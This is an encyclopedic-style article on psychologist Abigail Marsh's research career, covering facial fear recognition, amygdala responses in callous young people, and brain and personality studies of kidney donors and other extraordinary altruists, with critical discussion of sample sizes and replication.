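# Abigail Marsh: career and research on fear, psychopathy and altruism

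## Education and early experiments on recognising fear

Abigail Marsh (born 1976) is an American psychologist and neuroscientist at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C., where she directs the Laboratory on Social and Affective Neuroscience. She studies why some people make real sacrifices to help strangers and why others hurt people without remorse. Her work drew attention because it connects both extremes to a single skill, recognising fear in other people's faces.

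A fear expression is the face of a frightened person, with wide eyes, raised brows and an open mouth. Psychologists study it as a signal to others. The amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain, helps people respond to threats and recognise fear in others. Some of the evidence for its role in recognising fear comes from a woman known to researchers as SM, who has damage to the amygdala on both sides and, according to Georgetown University, cannot recognise signs of fear in others. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, is involved in weighing options and choosing. To observe activity in either region, researchers mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner detects changes in blood oxygen, from which researchers infer where the brain has become more active.

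Empathy means understanding or sharing what another person feels. It differs from caring about that person's welfare, since a confidence trickster may read a victim's worries very well. People can also care about others without fully understanding their feelings. Marsh and her colleagues studied SM, who has amygdala damage, and found that SM was impaired at predicting other people's fear but made normal moral judgements about causing it. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex has long been associated with social indifference, but Dolan (2026), in *Brain damage linked to "pseudopsychopathy" may not reduce the will to empathize*, reported that patients with such damage opted into empathy-inducing tasks as often as healthy adults did.

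Marsh took a BA in psychology at Dartmouth College in 1999 and a PhD in social psychology in 2004, according to her biography on Edge, a website that publishes essays by scientists. The doctorate was from Harvard University, where she had taken an MA in 2001. Her supervisor was Nalini Ambady, a social psychologist known for showing how much people can judge correctly from a few seconds of someone's behaviour. Neurotree, an online family tree of supervisors and students, lists her dissertation as "Prosocial behavior and the recognition of distress from facial expressions". Prosocial behaviour means acts that benefit other people. The dissertation examined how differences between people in such behaviour relate to their ability to recognise signs of distress, above all fearful expressions, according to a staff profile from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), where Marsh went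 next.

Marsh has since given a more personal reason for her interest. In a video interview on Big Think's page *Abigail Marsh*, she says human nature cannot be fundamentally selfish, in part because a stranger saved her life when she was 19. She said in a 2016 TED talk that her car had spun to a stop in the fast lane of a motorway, facing oncoming traffic, and the man ran across the lanes, restarted the engine and drove her to safety. She stated this motive in retrospect, and a single rescue is limited evidence. It counts against the view that nobody ever acts unselfishly, but it doesn't show how such people differ from the drivers who went past.

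### Does a frightened face repel or attract?

A frightened person has usually noticed something dangerous but is also in trouble, so an observer might take a fearful face as a warning to be wary and perhaps keep away, or as a plea to come closer and help. When Marsh began, many researchers assumed it was a warning and used fearful faces, along with angry ones, as threatening stimuli. This assumption affects how brain scans are interpreted, because a scan alone does not show whether a volunteer's amygdala is responding to danger or to another person's distress when the volunteer sees a photograph of a frightened stranger. In *Fear signals vulnerability and appeasement, not threat*, Marsh (2023) objected that psychologists and neuroscientists still commonly treat fearful expressions as threat cues, although displays of fear typically bring care and assistance both in the laboratory and outside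 it.

Marsh, Ambady and the Dartmouth psychologist Robert Kleck tested the two views in *The effects of fear and anger facial expressions* (2005). Participants categorised photographs of fearful and angry faces by moving a lever. Such tasks are based on the idea that pulling a lever towards oneself resembles drawing something near, pushing it away resembles keeping something off, and people are quicker at whichever movement suits their inclination. The two expressions, which researchers had been using more or less interchangeably, had opposite effects. Anger made avoidance movements easier, as one would expect of a threat, while fear made approach movements easier.

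This is good evidence against grouping fear and anger together, but weaker evidence that fear draws help. The experiment measured differences in reaction time to photographs, and nobody in it needed help. The meaning of the movement is also open to some dispute, because people pull things they like towards them but also pull their hands back from hot stoves.

Marsh, Kleck and Reginald Adams proposed that a frightened face attracts others because it makes an adult look like a baby. Wide eyes and high eyebrows are typical of babies, whereas the lowered brow of anger makes a face look more mature. According to a Dartmouth article on Marsh's work, the fear expression may trigger a caregiving response that draws the observer towards the frightened person. The researchers also proposed that expressions evolved into their present form because the resemblance was useful to those who made them.

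Another research team used connectionist models, which are simple artificial neural networks, to score how much different facial expressions resemble babies' faces. The networks had not learned cultural stereotypes about babies and emotions, such as the idea that frightened people are helpless like babies, so these could not affect the scores. Expressions differed in their likeness to babies' faces in the way the hypothesis requires. This likeness explained some, but not all, of people's impressions of the faces, independently of attractiveness. However, a present-day resemblance is compatible with more than one evolutionary history.

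Later work suggests that neither the warning view nor the plea view is right about a fearful face seen without context. In *Situational Context and Perceived Threat Modulate Approachability Judgements to Emotional Faces*, Willis, Windsor and colleagues (2015) asked 52 people, 39 of them women, to rate how willing they would be to approach the person in a photograph, on a scale from −4 to +4. Participants rated the photographs once with no further information, once while imagining that they were lost and needed directions, and once while imagining that the person in the photograph had just dropped a pile of books outside a library. They rated fearful faces as approachable when the person had dropped the books and as unapproachable when they themselves needed directions. The difference between these two scenarios was 1.83 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychological experiment.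 Without a scenario, the average rating of fearful faces did not differ reliably from zero.

Participants found fearful faces no more threatening than neutral ones, and much less threatening than angry ones, which supports Marsh's argument that fear is a poor stand-in for threat. But they responded to sad faces almost exactly as they did to fearful ones, with a gap of 1.97 standard deviations between the two settings. Since sad faces share whatever quality in fearful faces invites help, the infantile look of wide eyes and high brows is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The participants were answering about imagined encounters, so their answers required no sacrifice.

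### Fear recognition and helping

Two studies from the dissertation examined sympathy rather than approach. In the first, participants said they would feel more sympathy for people with fearful or sad faces than for people with neutral ones, and would be more willing to help them. In the second, Marsh and Ambady showed participants either fearful or neutral faces and then had them read short stories about people in mild distress. Those who had seen fearful faces reported more sympathy for the characters and more desire to help them, and the increase was greatest among participants who did best on a standard test of recognising fear. This study measured only a stated desire to help fictional characters.

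Marsh, Kozak and Ambady then measured behaviour in three studies, published in the journal *Emotion* in 2007 as *Accurate identification of fear facial expressions predicts prosocial behavior*. In each study, they measured how accurately participants identified fear in photographs of faces, gave the same participants an opportunity to be generous, and tested whether accuracy and generosity were correlated.

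Study 1 used a classic altruism procedure from social psychology, in which participants learn of a victim in need and can offer money and time. Those who identified fear more accurately offered more of both. Such offers are an imperfect measure of kindness because they also depend on how much money and free time a person has.

For Studies 2 and 3 the researchers therefore devised a new task to control for confounding variables, which Marsh described in an interview that tyi.co.za reposted. Participants rated how attractive other people were, after being told either that the person would learn of the rating or that the person would not. A generous rating was a small kindness only if the person would learn of it, and giving one required no money or spare time. Accuracy in recognising fear again predicted who behaved more kindly. In Study 3 it was a better predictor than the participant's gender,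 mood or score on an empathy scale.

The comparison with the empathy scale is the most striking result and the easiest to overstate. The scale relies on people's descriptions of themselves, and most people like to think they are sympathetic. A recognition test has right and wrong answers, so it is harder for people to inflate their scores. Fear recognition may have outperformed the empathy scale partly because the test was a better measure. If so, the result shows a weakness in self-reports and doesn't suggest that empathy matters less.

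These correlations show that generosity and accuracy at recognising fear vary together. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the pattern appeared in three studies with two quite different measures of generosity. But the correlations do not show that recognising fear makes people kind. Kind people may pay more attention to faces and become better at reading them with practice. It is also possible that some participants take experiments more seriously than others, and so both label the photographs with care and respond earnestly to the victim. A single laboratory study also gives an imprecise estimate of the size of a relationship. If fifty people yield a correlation of 0.3, for instance, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.53, or from almost no relationship to a strong one.

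There is a more specific worry about fear. Nearly everyone recognises a happy face, so scores for happiness hardly vary, and a score that hardly varies cannot predict anything. Fear might then predict helping merely because it is difficult. The evidence in *The Role of Perspective-Taking on Ability to Recognize Fear* tells somewhat against this. In that study of adults without psychiatric conditions, accuracy was lowest for anger and fear, yet only accuracy for fear had a significant correlation with perspective-taking, the ability to see things from another person's point of view. Had difficulty been all that mattered, anger should have done about as well. (A significant result for one emotion and a non-significant result for another do not, strictly, prove that the two differ.)

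None of the later studies described here repeats the 2007 design, but several bear on the links within it. *Facial expression adaptation impairs perceived social signal across expressions*, an experiment on visual adaptation, comes closest to a causal test. After 18 people adapted to fearful faces, they judged fearful faces to be less in need of help than they had before. Their ratings of sad faces did not change significantly. The adaptation altered how people saw the faces, and their judgements of need changed too, but they did not have to act on those judgements.

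*The neurodevelopmental precursors of altruistic behavior in infancy* reported that babies' responses to fearful faces at seven months predicted altruistic behaviour at fourteen months, while their responses to happy and angry faces did not. This helps establish the order of events, since babies that young are unlikely to have become sensitive to fear through a long habit of helping. However, a baby's response to a face differs from an adult's correct label for it. *The contribution of emotional empathy to approachability judgments assigned to emotional faces* reported a less favourable result, in which more empathic adults were readier to approach and help people with sad faces but not people with fearful ones.

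Standard photograph sets show people posing an expression, and the correct answer is the emotion that the poser was asked to show. In *Real-life intense fear is communicated through context, not facial expressions*, researchers instead used videos of people jumping from heights, suffering physical attacks or facing the object of a phobia. Viewers could not reliably recognise fear from the face alone, but they could from the surroundings with the face removed. The context included posture, according to the press release on AlphaGalileo, and Marsh's own review, *Understanding amygdala responsiveness to fearful expressions through the lens of psychopathy* (2015), also covers voices and postures as well as faces. The association that Marsh, Kozak and Ambady found still stands, because something in the photograph test evidently tracked generosity, but it is doubtful whether this was skill at reading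 the faces of people who are really frightened. A closer test would resemble the studies that Zaki (2009) discusses, in which perceivers wrote down what they thought a person had been thinking or feeling and researchers compared this with the person's own account.

In the reposted interview, Marsh called the link between fear recognition and kindness "a massive correlation" and said she had found it very strange. She followed it up with more studies of altruism, during which she came across research on psychopathy, a set of traits that includes callousness and a lack of remorse. She learned that people with these traits were notably bad at recognising fear.

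## The National Institute of Mental Health and callous young people

Marsh joined the National Institute of Mental Health in 2004, straight after her doctorate, and stayed until 2008. She was a postdoctoral fellow in its Unit on Affective Cognitive Neuroscience, where James Blair mentored her. According to NIMH, she used behavioural tests and brain imaging with healthy people and patients. Blair had a theory of why psychopathic people are bad at recognising fear and why this might make them dangerous. Much of Marsh's research since then has tested parts of it. She received the Richard J. Wyatt award in 2007.

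### Callous-unemotional traits

The term psychopathy is usually used for adults. In children and adolescents, researchers look for callous-unemotional traits, meaning low empathy, little guilt and little concern for other people. These traits differ from conduct problems, which are persistent aggression, rule-breaking or defiance, because a child can behave in these ways and still feel guilty afterwards. Psychiatrists diagnose conduct problems mainly as oppositional defiant disorder or conduct disorder. *Attentional Orientation Patterns toward Emotional Faces and Temperamental Correlates* (Susa Erdogan, Benga and Marină, 2017) describes the first as irritability and defiance of adults, and the second as behaviour such as fighting, bullying, stealing and vandalism.

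About a third of children with clinically significant conduct problems also have high callous-unemotional traits, according to *Mapping neural activity patterns to contextualized fearful facial expressions* (Rhoads, Cardinale and colleagues, 2020). Clinicians using DSM-5, the current American diagnostic manual, can identify these children by adding "with limited prosocial emotions" to a diagnosis of conduct disorder.

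Young people with conduct disorder may be aggressive for opposite reasons, depending on whether they have high callous-unemotional traits. *Role of Callous and Unemotional (CU) Traits on the Development of Youth*, a systematic review from 2021, links high levels of these traits to a weak amygdala response to fear and to deliberate aggression. Young people who have conduct disorder without these traits tend to show an unusually strong response and to react aggressively when they feel threatened. The reviewers also warned that brain-imaging results are less consistent in children than in adults.

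Researchers measure callous-unemotional traits with questionnaires and interviews. For the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits, a parent and the child answer the same items separately, and researchers keep the higher score on each item because either may understate the child's coldness. The inventory has callous, uncaring and unemotional subscales. The unemotional subscale is the least reliable. When Rhoads and colleagues gave the inventory to 30 adolescents, answers to the unemotional items agreed with one another only weakly.

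### Blair's hypothesis

*Law, Responsibility, and the Brain* explains that in the early version of Blair's theory, the violence inhibition model, signs of distress such as sad and fearful faces normally restrain an attacker. *Atypical Neural Responses During Face Processing in Female Adolescents With Conduct Disorder* describes the later version, the Integrated Emotion Systems model, which adds an account of how children learn.

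When one child shoves another off a swing and the second child looks frightened or starts to cry, most children find the sight unpleasant. The amygdala, which also helps people learn from punishment, links the unpleasant feeling to the shove, and after enough such episodes the child stops shoving. A child whose amygdala responds only weakly to the frightened face feels little discomfort to learn from, but still finds the swing rewarding. Such a child should be especially prone to instrumental aggression, which is violence used to get something. The theory also predicts that people with callous-unemotional traits should be poor at recognising fear and sadness, and that their brains should respond weakly to both. This prediction is easier to test in a laboratory.

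Early evidence came from similarities between psychopathic people and patients with amygdala damage. *Deficits in facial expression recognition in male adolescents* reports that both groups are slow to learn that a signal predicts something unpleasant, recognise fear poorly, and show a smaller than usual increase in their startle reflex when they see unpleasant pictures. But similar symptoms can have different causes, and the paper also cites a scanning study of adult psychopaths in which fearful faces produced less activity than usual in the fusiform gyrus, which processes faces, but a normal response in the amygdala.

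### The two papers of 2008

Marsh and her colleagues tested the theory in young people and published the results in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* in 2008 as *Reduced Amygdala Response to Fearful Expressions in Children and Adolescents*. They scanned 36 people aged 10 to 17, in three groups of 12. One group had callous-unemotional traits together with conduct disorder or oppositional defiant disorder, another had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and the third was healthy. They included the ADHD group because ADHD often accompanies callous-unemotional traits and makes people impulsive, so it might have explained any difference.

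There is no standard cutoff score for callousness in children, so the researchers required a score of at least 20 out of 40 on each of two measures, a questionnaire for parents and an interview-based checklist. In the scanner, participants saw neutral, fearful and angry faces and pressed a button to indicate whether each was a man or a woman. The researchers had used a computer to reduce some of the fearful and angry expressions to half strength and exaggerate others.

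Fearful faces activated the right amygdala more than neutral faces did in the healthy and ADHD groups, but not in the callous group. In the callous group, amygdala activity was also less closely coupled with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Among the 11 callous participants with complete data, the coupling was weaker in those with more severe traits (r = −0.65).

The reported statistics imply that the healthy and callous groups differed by about 1.2 standard deviations in their response to fearful faces. With 12 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.1. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers measured the difference in a part of the amygdala they had selected because it showed one. The correlation of −0.65 is just as imprecise, and could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to −0.9.

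The results for anger are also weak evidence that the deficit is specific to fear. The groups did not differ in their amygdala responses to angry faces, but angry faces did not activate the amygdala more than neutral ones in any group, so there was no heightened response for callousness to reduce.

The experiment also did not test whether a weak response leads to violence. Marsh's laboratory came closer to testing this in 2014 with a study of children with conduct problems. *Raging Hormones* cites that study as evidence that the amygdala's response to distress explains the link between callous-unemotional traits and deliberate aggression. But this explanation is statistical, and correlations cannot establish which of these came first.

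Marsh and Blair's other 2008 paper was a meta-analysis of 20 studies of how well antisocial groups recognised six facial expressions. Antisocial people had particular trouble recognising fear. Task difficulty did not fully account for this, which suggests that they did not struggle with fear only because it is hard to recognise. However, as *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* points out, Marsh and Blair found no difference between psychopathic and non-psychopathic antisocial people. If callousness caused the difficulty, the psychopathic group should have done worse.

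### Callousness or conduct problems?

Studies of other samples replicated the scanning result. *Amygdala Hypoactivity to Fearful Faces in Boys With Conduct Problems* (2009) reported a reduced response in boys with both conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits. *Amygdala response to preattentive masked fear in children* (2012) gives the clearest evidence that callousness itself is linked to the reduced response. Researchers showed boys fearful faces for 17 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice, and then covered each with another image. The right amygdala responded less in 15 boys with conduct problems and high callous-unemotional traits than in 15 with conduct problems and low ones. Differences in conduct disorder, ADHD, anxiety or depression did not explain the result.

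Other researchers found no such link. Susa Erdogan and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Dotterer and colleagues of adolescents with mild antisocial behaviour, in which callous-unemotional traits did not predict the amygdala's response to fearful or angry faces, though antisocial behaviour did predict a stronger response to angry faces. In a sample of young, low-income urban men, Hyde and colleagues found that antisocial behaviour was associated with a weaker amygdala response to fearful faces, but callous-unemotional traits were not.

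Marsh and her co-authors replied to Dotterer and colleagues in *Independent Impacts of Maltreatment and Amygdala Volume on Worsening Callous-Unemotional Traits* (2025). They argued, fairly, that nearly everyone in that sample had low callous-unemotional scores, so there was little variation to detect. They also objected that the experiment had combined fearful and angry faces, which is hard to reconcile with Susa Erdogan and colleagues' account of separate results for each. They acknowledged another null result that low scores are less likely to explain, because it came from a community sample at very high risk of conduct problems.

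*Emotion processing in youths with conduct problems* (Berluti, Ploe and Marsh, 2023) combined 23 fMRI studies of 606 young people with conduct problems and 459 without. Those with conduct problems had a weaker response in the right amygdala, both to unpleasant images in general and to fearful faces. The left amygdala showed no difference. Only five of the studies contributed to the amygdala result for fearful faces, so that result rests on far fewer young people than the full analysis. The five did not include the 2008 experiment, so they are a useful check on its findings, although one of them came from Marsh's own laboratory.

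Berluti and colleagues preregistered a prediction that the reduction would be greater in young people with callous-unemotional traits, but the meta-analysis did not find this. Their best reply is that the studies could hardly have revealed a relationship even if one existed, because average callous-unemotional scores in the studies of fearful faces ranged only from 68 to 74 per cent of the maximum. This narrow range also means that the meta-analysis supports a claim about conduct problems more than one about callousness.

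The 2025 study offers another explanation. It used brain scans of 161 people aged 8 to 17 from the Seattle area, just over half of whom had been maltreated. Those with more callous-unemotional traits had a weaker right-amygdala response to fearful faces, but the relationship was strongest at the low end of the scale and flattened out further up. If this is right, callous children will differ from healthy ones, but moderately and severely callous children will have similar responses, so researchers who compare only antisocial young people with one another will find little difference.

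The evidence for this curve is weak. The researchers had no dedicated measure of callousness, so they built one from ten items in general behaviour questionnaires, including poor schoolwork and failing to finish things. They also did not correct for the number of tests they ran, and the basic association with the right amygdala only just reached significance (p = 0.044).

The researchers assessed 117 of the participants again 18 months later, and the results posed a more serious problem for Blair's hypothesis. Maltreatment predicted whose callous-unemotional traits would worsen, and in some analyses a small left amygdala did too, but the amygdala's response to fear at the start did not. If weak responses to distress make children callous, one would expect them to predict worsening. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the youngest participants were already eight, perhaps too old for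 the most important learning, and that amygdala activity is harder to measure reliably than amygdala size.

### What are the faces afraid of?

Rhoads and colleagues showed adolescents frightened faces in a scanner. They tried to remove the faces' ambiguity by saying beforehand whether the people were afraid for the adolescents, afraid of them or afraid for themselves. They scanned 37 participants and analysed data from 30, excluding those who moved too much or failed attention checks.

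Callous-unemotional traits predicted amygdala activity only when the people shown were afraid for themselves. In that condition, adolescents with higher callousness scores had less average activity in the right amygdala (a correlation of −0.41, p = 0.02). There was no such link when the faces came without context or when the people were afraid of the viewer, although Blair's hypothesis most obviously concerns a victim who fears the viewer. The researchers tested four scores in three contexts on both sides of the brain, so one result of this strength could easily arise by chance.

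The researchers also compared every possible pair of participants, 435 in all, to see whose brains responded in similar patterns. Highly callous adolescents responded similarly to one another in many regions that interpret faces and social situations, while the responses of less callous adolescents varied more from person to person. This is hard to interpret because two people can show the same pattern even when one brain is much more active than the other.

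### Evidence from amygdala damage

Brain scans of healthy or callous people yield correlations. Studies of people with amygdala damage come closer to showing causes, but damage on both sides is so rare that each study depends on very few patients. *Bilateral amygdala damage linked to impaired ability to predict others' fear*, by Cardinale, Reber and colleagues (2021), found that such patients struggle to predict other people's fear but not their other emotions. The researchers used written scenarios without faces, so a problem with vision or with looking at people's eyes cannot explain the result. They concluded that the patients had an impaired concept of fear, perhaps because people understand others' fear partly through their own.

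An earlier experiment seems to conflict with this conclusion. In *Spared ability to recognise fear from static and moving whole-body cues*, SM and a second patient with damage to both amygdalas identified fear from postures and movements as well as healthy people did. Someone with no grasp of fear should have struggled with this task too. Perhaps people can label a cowering body as afraid just by knowing how frightened people behave, but need a sense of what frightens others to predict fear.

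Blair's hypothesis is compatible with the patients' normal moral judgements about frightening others, because it concerns an amygdala that works poorly from early in life, and because knowing that an act is wrong is different from being put off by it. Still, those judgements mean that amygdala damage alone does not make people morally indifferent to others' fear.

More recent research suggests that the amygdala affects generosity in another way. In *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025) studied people with damage to one part of the amygdala. Most people give less to strangers than to friends, but these patients' generosity fell more steeply with social distance. Differences in empathy did not explain the steeper decline. Jack van Honk, one of the researchers, proposes that this part of the amygdala helps people decide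 who matters to them. Phelps, a scientist not involved in the project, told Popular Science in *A social compass in the brain* that the idea was intriguing but not yet entirely convincing.

### Is fear special?

Dawel, O'Kearney and colleagues, in *Not just fear and sadness* (2012), challenged the idea that psychopathy specifically impairs the recognition of distress. They concluded from a meta-analysis of 26 studies with 1,376 participants that the deficits are pervasive, extending to other emotions and to voices as well as faces. *Difficulties in facial emotion recognition* (2022) reported that people with more psychopathic traits were less accurate at recognizing every emotion tested.

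Callous people may have a general weakness in recognizing emotions and a greater one for fear, the pattern Marsh and Blair had reported in antisocial groups. A simpler explanation is that they pay less attention to faces. Susa Erdogan and colleagues note that the difficulty with fear and sadness shrinks or disappears when researchers exaggerate the expressions or direct children's attention to the eyes. But in *Amygdala response to preattentive masked fear in children*, boys with high callous-unemotional traits responded less even to faces shown for 17 milliseconds, which suggests that deliberate inattention does not fully explain the difficulty.

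### The case against psychopathy

The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, author of *Psychopathy Unmasked*, rejects the category of psychopathy. He thinks almost every claim about it has been refuted or has not been supported by experiments, and that people keep using the idea out of habit. Cooperman (2026), in *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*, quotes his argument that people with the diagnosis perform just like everyone else in empathy experiments, and that measures such as heart rate and skin conductance do not show the shallow emotions they supposedly have. Larsen also thinks the label obscures more than it explains. The murderer Ted Bundy, often described as the typical psychopath, had delusions, low self-esteem and problems with drugs or alcohol.

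The claim about empathy is too strong. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, a meta-analysis of 477 records covering 142,692 people, reported that people higher in psychopathy had less affective empathy (sharing what others feel) by 0.40 standard deviations and less cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel) by 0.22. Antisocial groups had a larger deficit in cognitive empathy, at 0.43, than in affective empathy, at 0.11. This difference is some reason to think that psychopathy is more than a harsher term for antisocial behaviour.

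But Larsen is right that the differences are modest. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.40 standard deviations means that the two groups overlap by about 84 per cent, and that roughly a third of ordinary people share others' feelings less than the average person high in psychopathy does. This counts heavily against the popular picture of psychopaths as a separate kind of person, but less against Marsh's view, since she later proposed a caring continuum on which people differ by degree.

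## Georgetown and the studies of extraordinary altruists

Marsh moved from NIMH to Georgetown University in 2008 and received tenure in October 2013. *11 faculty receive tenure*, in the student newspaper The Hoya, quotes her as saying she had wanted tenure since she was 20. She is now a professor in the Department of Psychology and the interdisciplinary programmes in neuroscience and cognitive science. Her laboratory studies how people understand what others think and feel, what drives them to help, and what keeps them from doing harm. Its methods include brain imaging, behavioural tests, genetics and drugs, according to Georgetown University's *Abigail Marsh, PhD*.

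The laboratory's early funding came from the child health institute of the US National Institutes of Health, the John Templeton Foundation and Georgetown itself, according to Big Questions Online. In 2017 the National Science Foundation awarded a three-year, $390,000 grant for work on altruism. In 2022 Lisa H. Michael, a Californian with family ties to people with psychopathy, gave $500,000. Georgetown University's *Georgetown Lab Receives Largest-Ever Donation for Psychopathy Research* describes this as the largest private gift ever for psychopathy research. Marsh and Michael also founded Psychopathy Is, a non-profit organisation that helps affected families and wants doctors to screen all children for callous-unemotional traits.

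The Society for Personality and Social Psychology made Marsh a fellow in 2016. In 2017 she won the S&R Foundation's $100,000 Kuno Award, for applied science that serves the social good. She was president of the Social and Affective Neuroscience Society from 2019 to 2021, and its *18th Annual Conference* (2026) lists her as one of the society's first six Fellows.

### From callous children to kidney donors

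If weak responses to other people's fear are linked to callousness, unusually caring people should recognise fear well, and their amygdalas should respond strongly to it. An article from Dartmouth calls the people Marsh hoped to find "anti-psychopaths".

Altruists are hard to identify in a laboratory, where generosity requires little sacrifice and somebody is usually watching. Marsh therefore looked for extraordinary altruists, people who had already done something rare, self-sacrificing or risky to benefit a stranger. Most of her studies use non-directed kidney donors, who undergo surgery and a painful recovery and can expect nothing back because they do not know the recipient. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) reports that 473 people in the United States donated this way in 2021, while 4,905 patients died waiting for a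 kidney.

This reasoning has a gap, however, because a non-directed donor decides without seeing the recipient's frightened face. NeuWrite San Diego's *Altruism* (2015) recounts that Angela Stimpson, who took part in Marsh's first donor study, had often wondered whether she had fulfilled her purpose in life, and then heard about the shortage of kidneys. Sensitivity to faces can hardly have directly prompted her decision to donate. At most, it could be a sign of a broader responsiveness to distress, including distress that a person only hears about.

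In Georgetown University's *Marsh Honored for Altruism Research* (2017), Marsh's team suggests that the brain system behind parental care responds in altruists to people in general as well as to their own children. This system includes pathways from the amygdala to the periaqueductal gray, a region of the brainstem. Its involvement would also explain why a baby-like expression of fear matters so much.

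Circumstances may also affect whether people donate. Marsh and her student Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz compared American states and found that those where people reported greater well-being had more non-directed donations per head between 1999 and 2010. The relationship held after they adjusted for income, inequality, education and health. Because the study compared states rather than individuals, it doesn't show that donors were happier than their neighbours.

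### The 2014 brain scans

Marsh, Brethel-Haurwitz and their colleagues reported the first scans of donors in *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (2014), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found donors through the Washington Regional Transplant Community, which arranges organ donations, and compared 19 of them with 20 people who had never donated an organ. As in the 2008 study of callous young people, participants looked at fearful, angry and neutral faces in a scanner. They also took a test of how well they recognised emotions.

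The right amygdala responded more strongly to fearful faces in kidney donors than in controls, and donors were relatively better at identifying fear, according to Georgetown University's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic*. The donors' right amygdala was also 8 per cent larger. Giant Freakin Robot's *Altruists May Have Different Brains Than The Rest Of Us* treats this size difference as suspect because the groups were so small.

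Two details make the results more convincing. *Psychopathy to Altruism*, a review by other researchers, notes that donors' brains tended to be larger overall, but the right amygdala was still larger after allowing for this. It also says that donors responded less than usual to angry faces. If they had simply paid more attention in the scanner, they should have responded more to anger as well.

The study's small size is a more serious problem. With groups of 19 and 20, an observed difference must reach about 0.65 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true difference were half a standard deviation, the study would detect it only about one time in three, and would exaggerate it whenever it did. MPR News' *The biology of altruism* (2014) also reported that most of the tests found no difference between donors' brains and other people's, so the positive results are a selection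 from a larger set of tests.

The paper won the 2014 Cozzarelli Prize in behavioural and social sciences. The Association for Psychological Science's *Marsh Receives Cozzarelli Prize for Outstanding Research on Altruism* lists the other authors as Georgetown's Sarah Stoycos, John VanMeter and Elise Cardinale, and the University of Washington's Paul Robinson. The economist Alvin Roth, who helped design systems for exchanging kidneys, mentioned the prize in his blog post *Non directed kidney donors* (2015), but said he was "somewhat skeptical of broad conclusions" from brain imaging.

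### Sharing a stranger's distress

Brethel-Haurwitz led an experiment, published in 2018, that tested how donors and controls responded to a real person in pain, rather than whether they recognised fear in photographs. The Psychologist reports that brain activity during participants' own pain overlapped more with activity during the stranger's pain in the 25 donors than in the 27 controls. In *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress in costly altruism* (2019), O’Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues analysed the same dataset in finer detail, with 29 donors and 28 controls. Because both papers draw on one experiment, their agreement is not a replication.

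Each participant briefly met a stranger, then watched the stranger wait for and feel painful pressure on the right thumbnail. They watched again after the researchers asked them to imagine how the stranger was feeling. Finally they went through the procedure themselves.

The researchers trained a computer program to distinguish painful from painless trials from the detailed pattern of a participant's brain activity during their own turn, then tested it on scans of the same participant watching the stranger. If it still succeeded, the patterns for one's own pain and for someone else's must have something in common. They also ran the test in reverse, and repeated the whole analysis for the anxious wait before the pain.

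During both the wait and the pain, donors' patterns were more alike than controls' in the anterior insula, a region involved in pain and fear. After the request to empathise, the groups no longer differed reliably for pain, but donors still showed more similarity for fear in part of the cingulate cortex. O'Connell and colleagues infer that most people can share a stranger's pain when asked, and that donors do so unprompted and are also better at sharing fear.

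This fits Marsh's emphasis on fear, though none of the group differences was in the amygdala. Several were significant only because the researchers had chosen the regions in advance and so had fewer comparisons to correct for.

The participants' own reports also fit the theory poorly. Donors rated the stranger's pain at 4.08 on average and controls rated it at 3.93, a negligible difference, and donors didn't rate the stranger's fear any higher than controls did. Either the scans detected something people cannot report, or the greater similarity makes little difference to how bad a stranger's suffering seems.

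The groups differed considerably in how much pressure they could tolerate. To make the procedure equally painful for everyone, the researchers set the pressure at an average of 40 pounds per square inch for donors and 26 for controls. The brain differences remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Still, people who tolerate pain well may find surgery less daunting, which could help explain why they donate even if they care no more than others do.

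### Moral judgement

In the 2022 study by Paige Amormino, Montana Ploe and Marsh, 61 donors and 58 controls completed questionnaires about morality. The researchers had registered their predictions beforehand, so the failed predictions are as informative as the confirmed ones.

The researchers had predicted ten differences between donors and controls and found two. Donors cared more about whether an act harms anyone. They also agreed more with impartial beneficence, the view that one should promote everybody's welfare equally, even at a cost to oneself. Each additional point on the impartial beneficence scale was associated with 65 per cent higher odds of being a donor (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 134 per cent). Donors were no more concerned than controls about fairness and no less concerned about loyalty or purity. The two groups also did not differ in how much they valued benevolence,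 power or pleasure, or in their willingness to harm one person to save several.

Donors' moral beliefs are thus mostly similar to other people's. Donors scored lower on one psychopathy questionnaire. On another, the overall difference was not statistically significant, but donors scored lower on meanness, the subscale closest to callousness. These results fit an explanation based on caring better than one based on general virtue.

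*Beliefs about humanity, not higher power, predict extraordinary altruism* (Amormino, O'Connell and colleagues, 2022) found, in a separate study of 56 donors and 75 controls, that donors were less likely to believe people can be truly evil, regardless of how religious or empathic they were. Doubting that people can be truly evil might encourage someone to help a stranger of unknown character, and helping might also strengthen that doubt.

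### Six kinds of altruist

Kidney donors might be unusual in ways unrelated to altruism, so Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023) also included other kinds of altruists in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*. They studied 554 people, of whom 347 were altruists: 132 non-directed kidney donors, 68 directed kidney donors (who give to a particular person), 55 donors of bone marrow or blood stem cells, 53 humanitarian aid workers, 27 people with Carnegie Medals for heroic rescues, and 12 liver donors.

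Honesty-humility, an unwillingness to gain at other people's expense, was the trait that best separated altruists from the 207 controls. Five of the six altruist groups scored higher on it than the controls did, all except the very small group of liver donors. Because the controls were younger and better educated than the altruists, the researchers also compared the altruists with samples matched for age and sex from a much larger personality survey, and honesty-humility again stood out. However, the scores are self-reported, and people who have donated a kidney have some reason to see themselves as unselfish.

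Four groups also reported less personal distress, meaning they are less inclined to become upset on their own account in an emergency. This refines the idea that altruists are sensitive to suffering, since someone overwhelmed by a crisis may be of little help in it.

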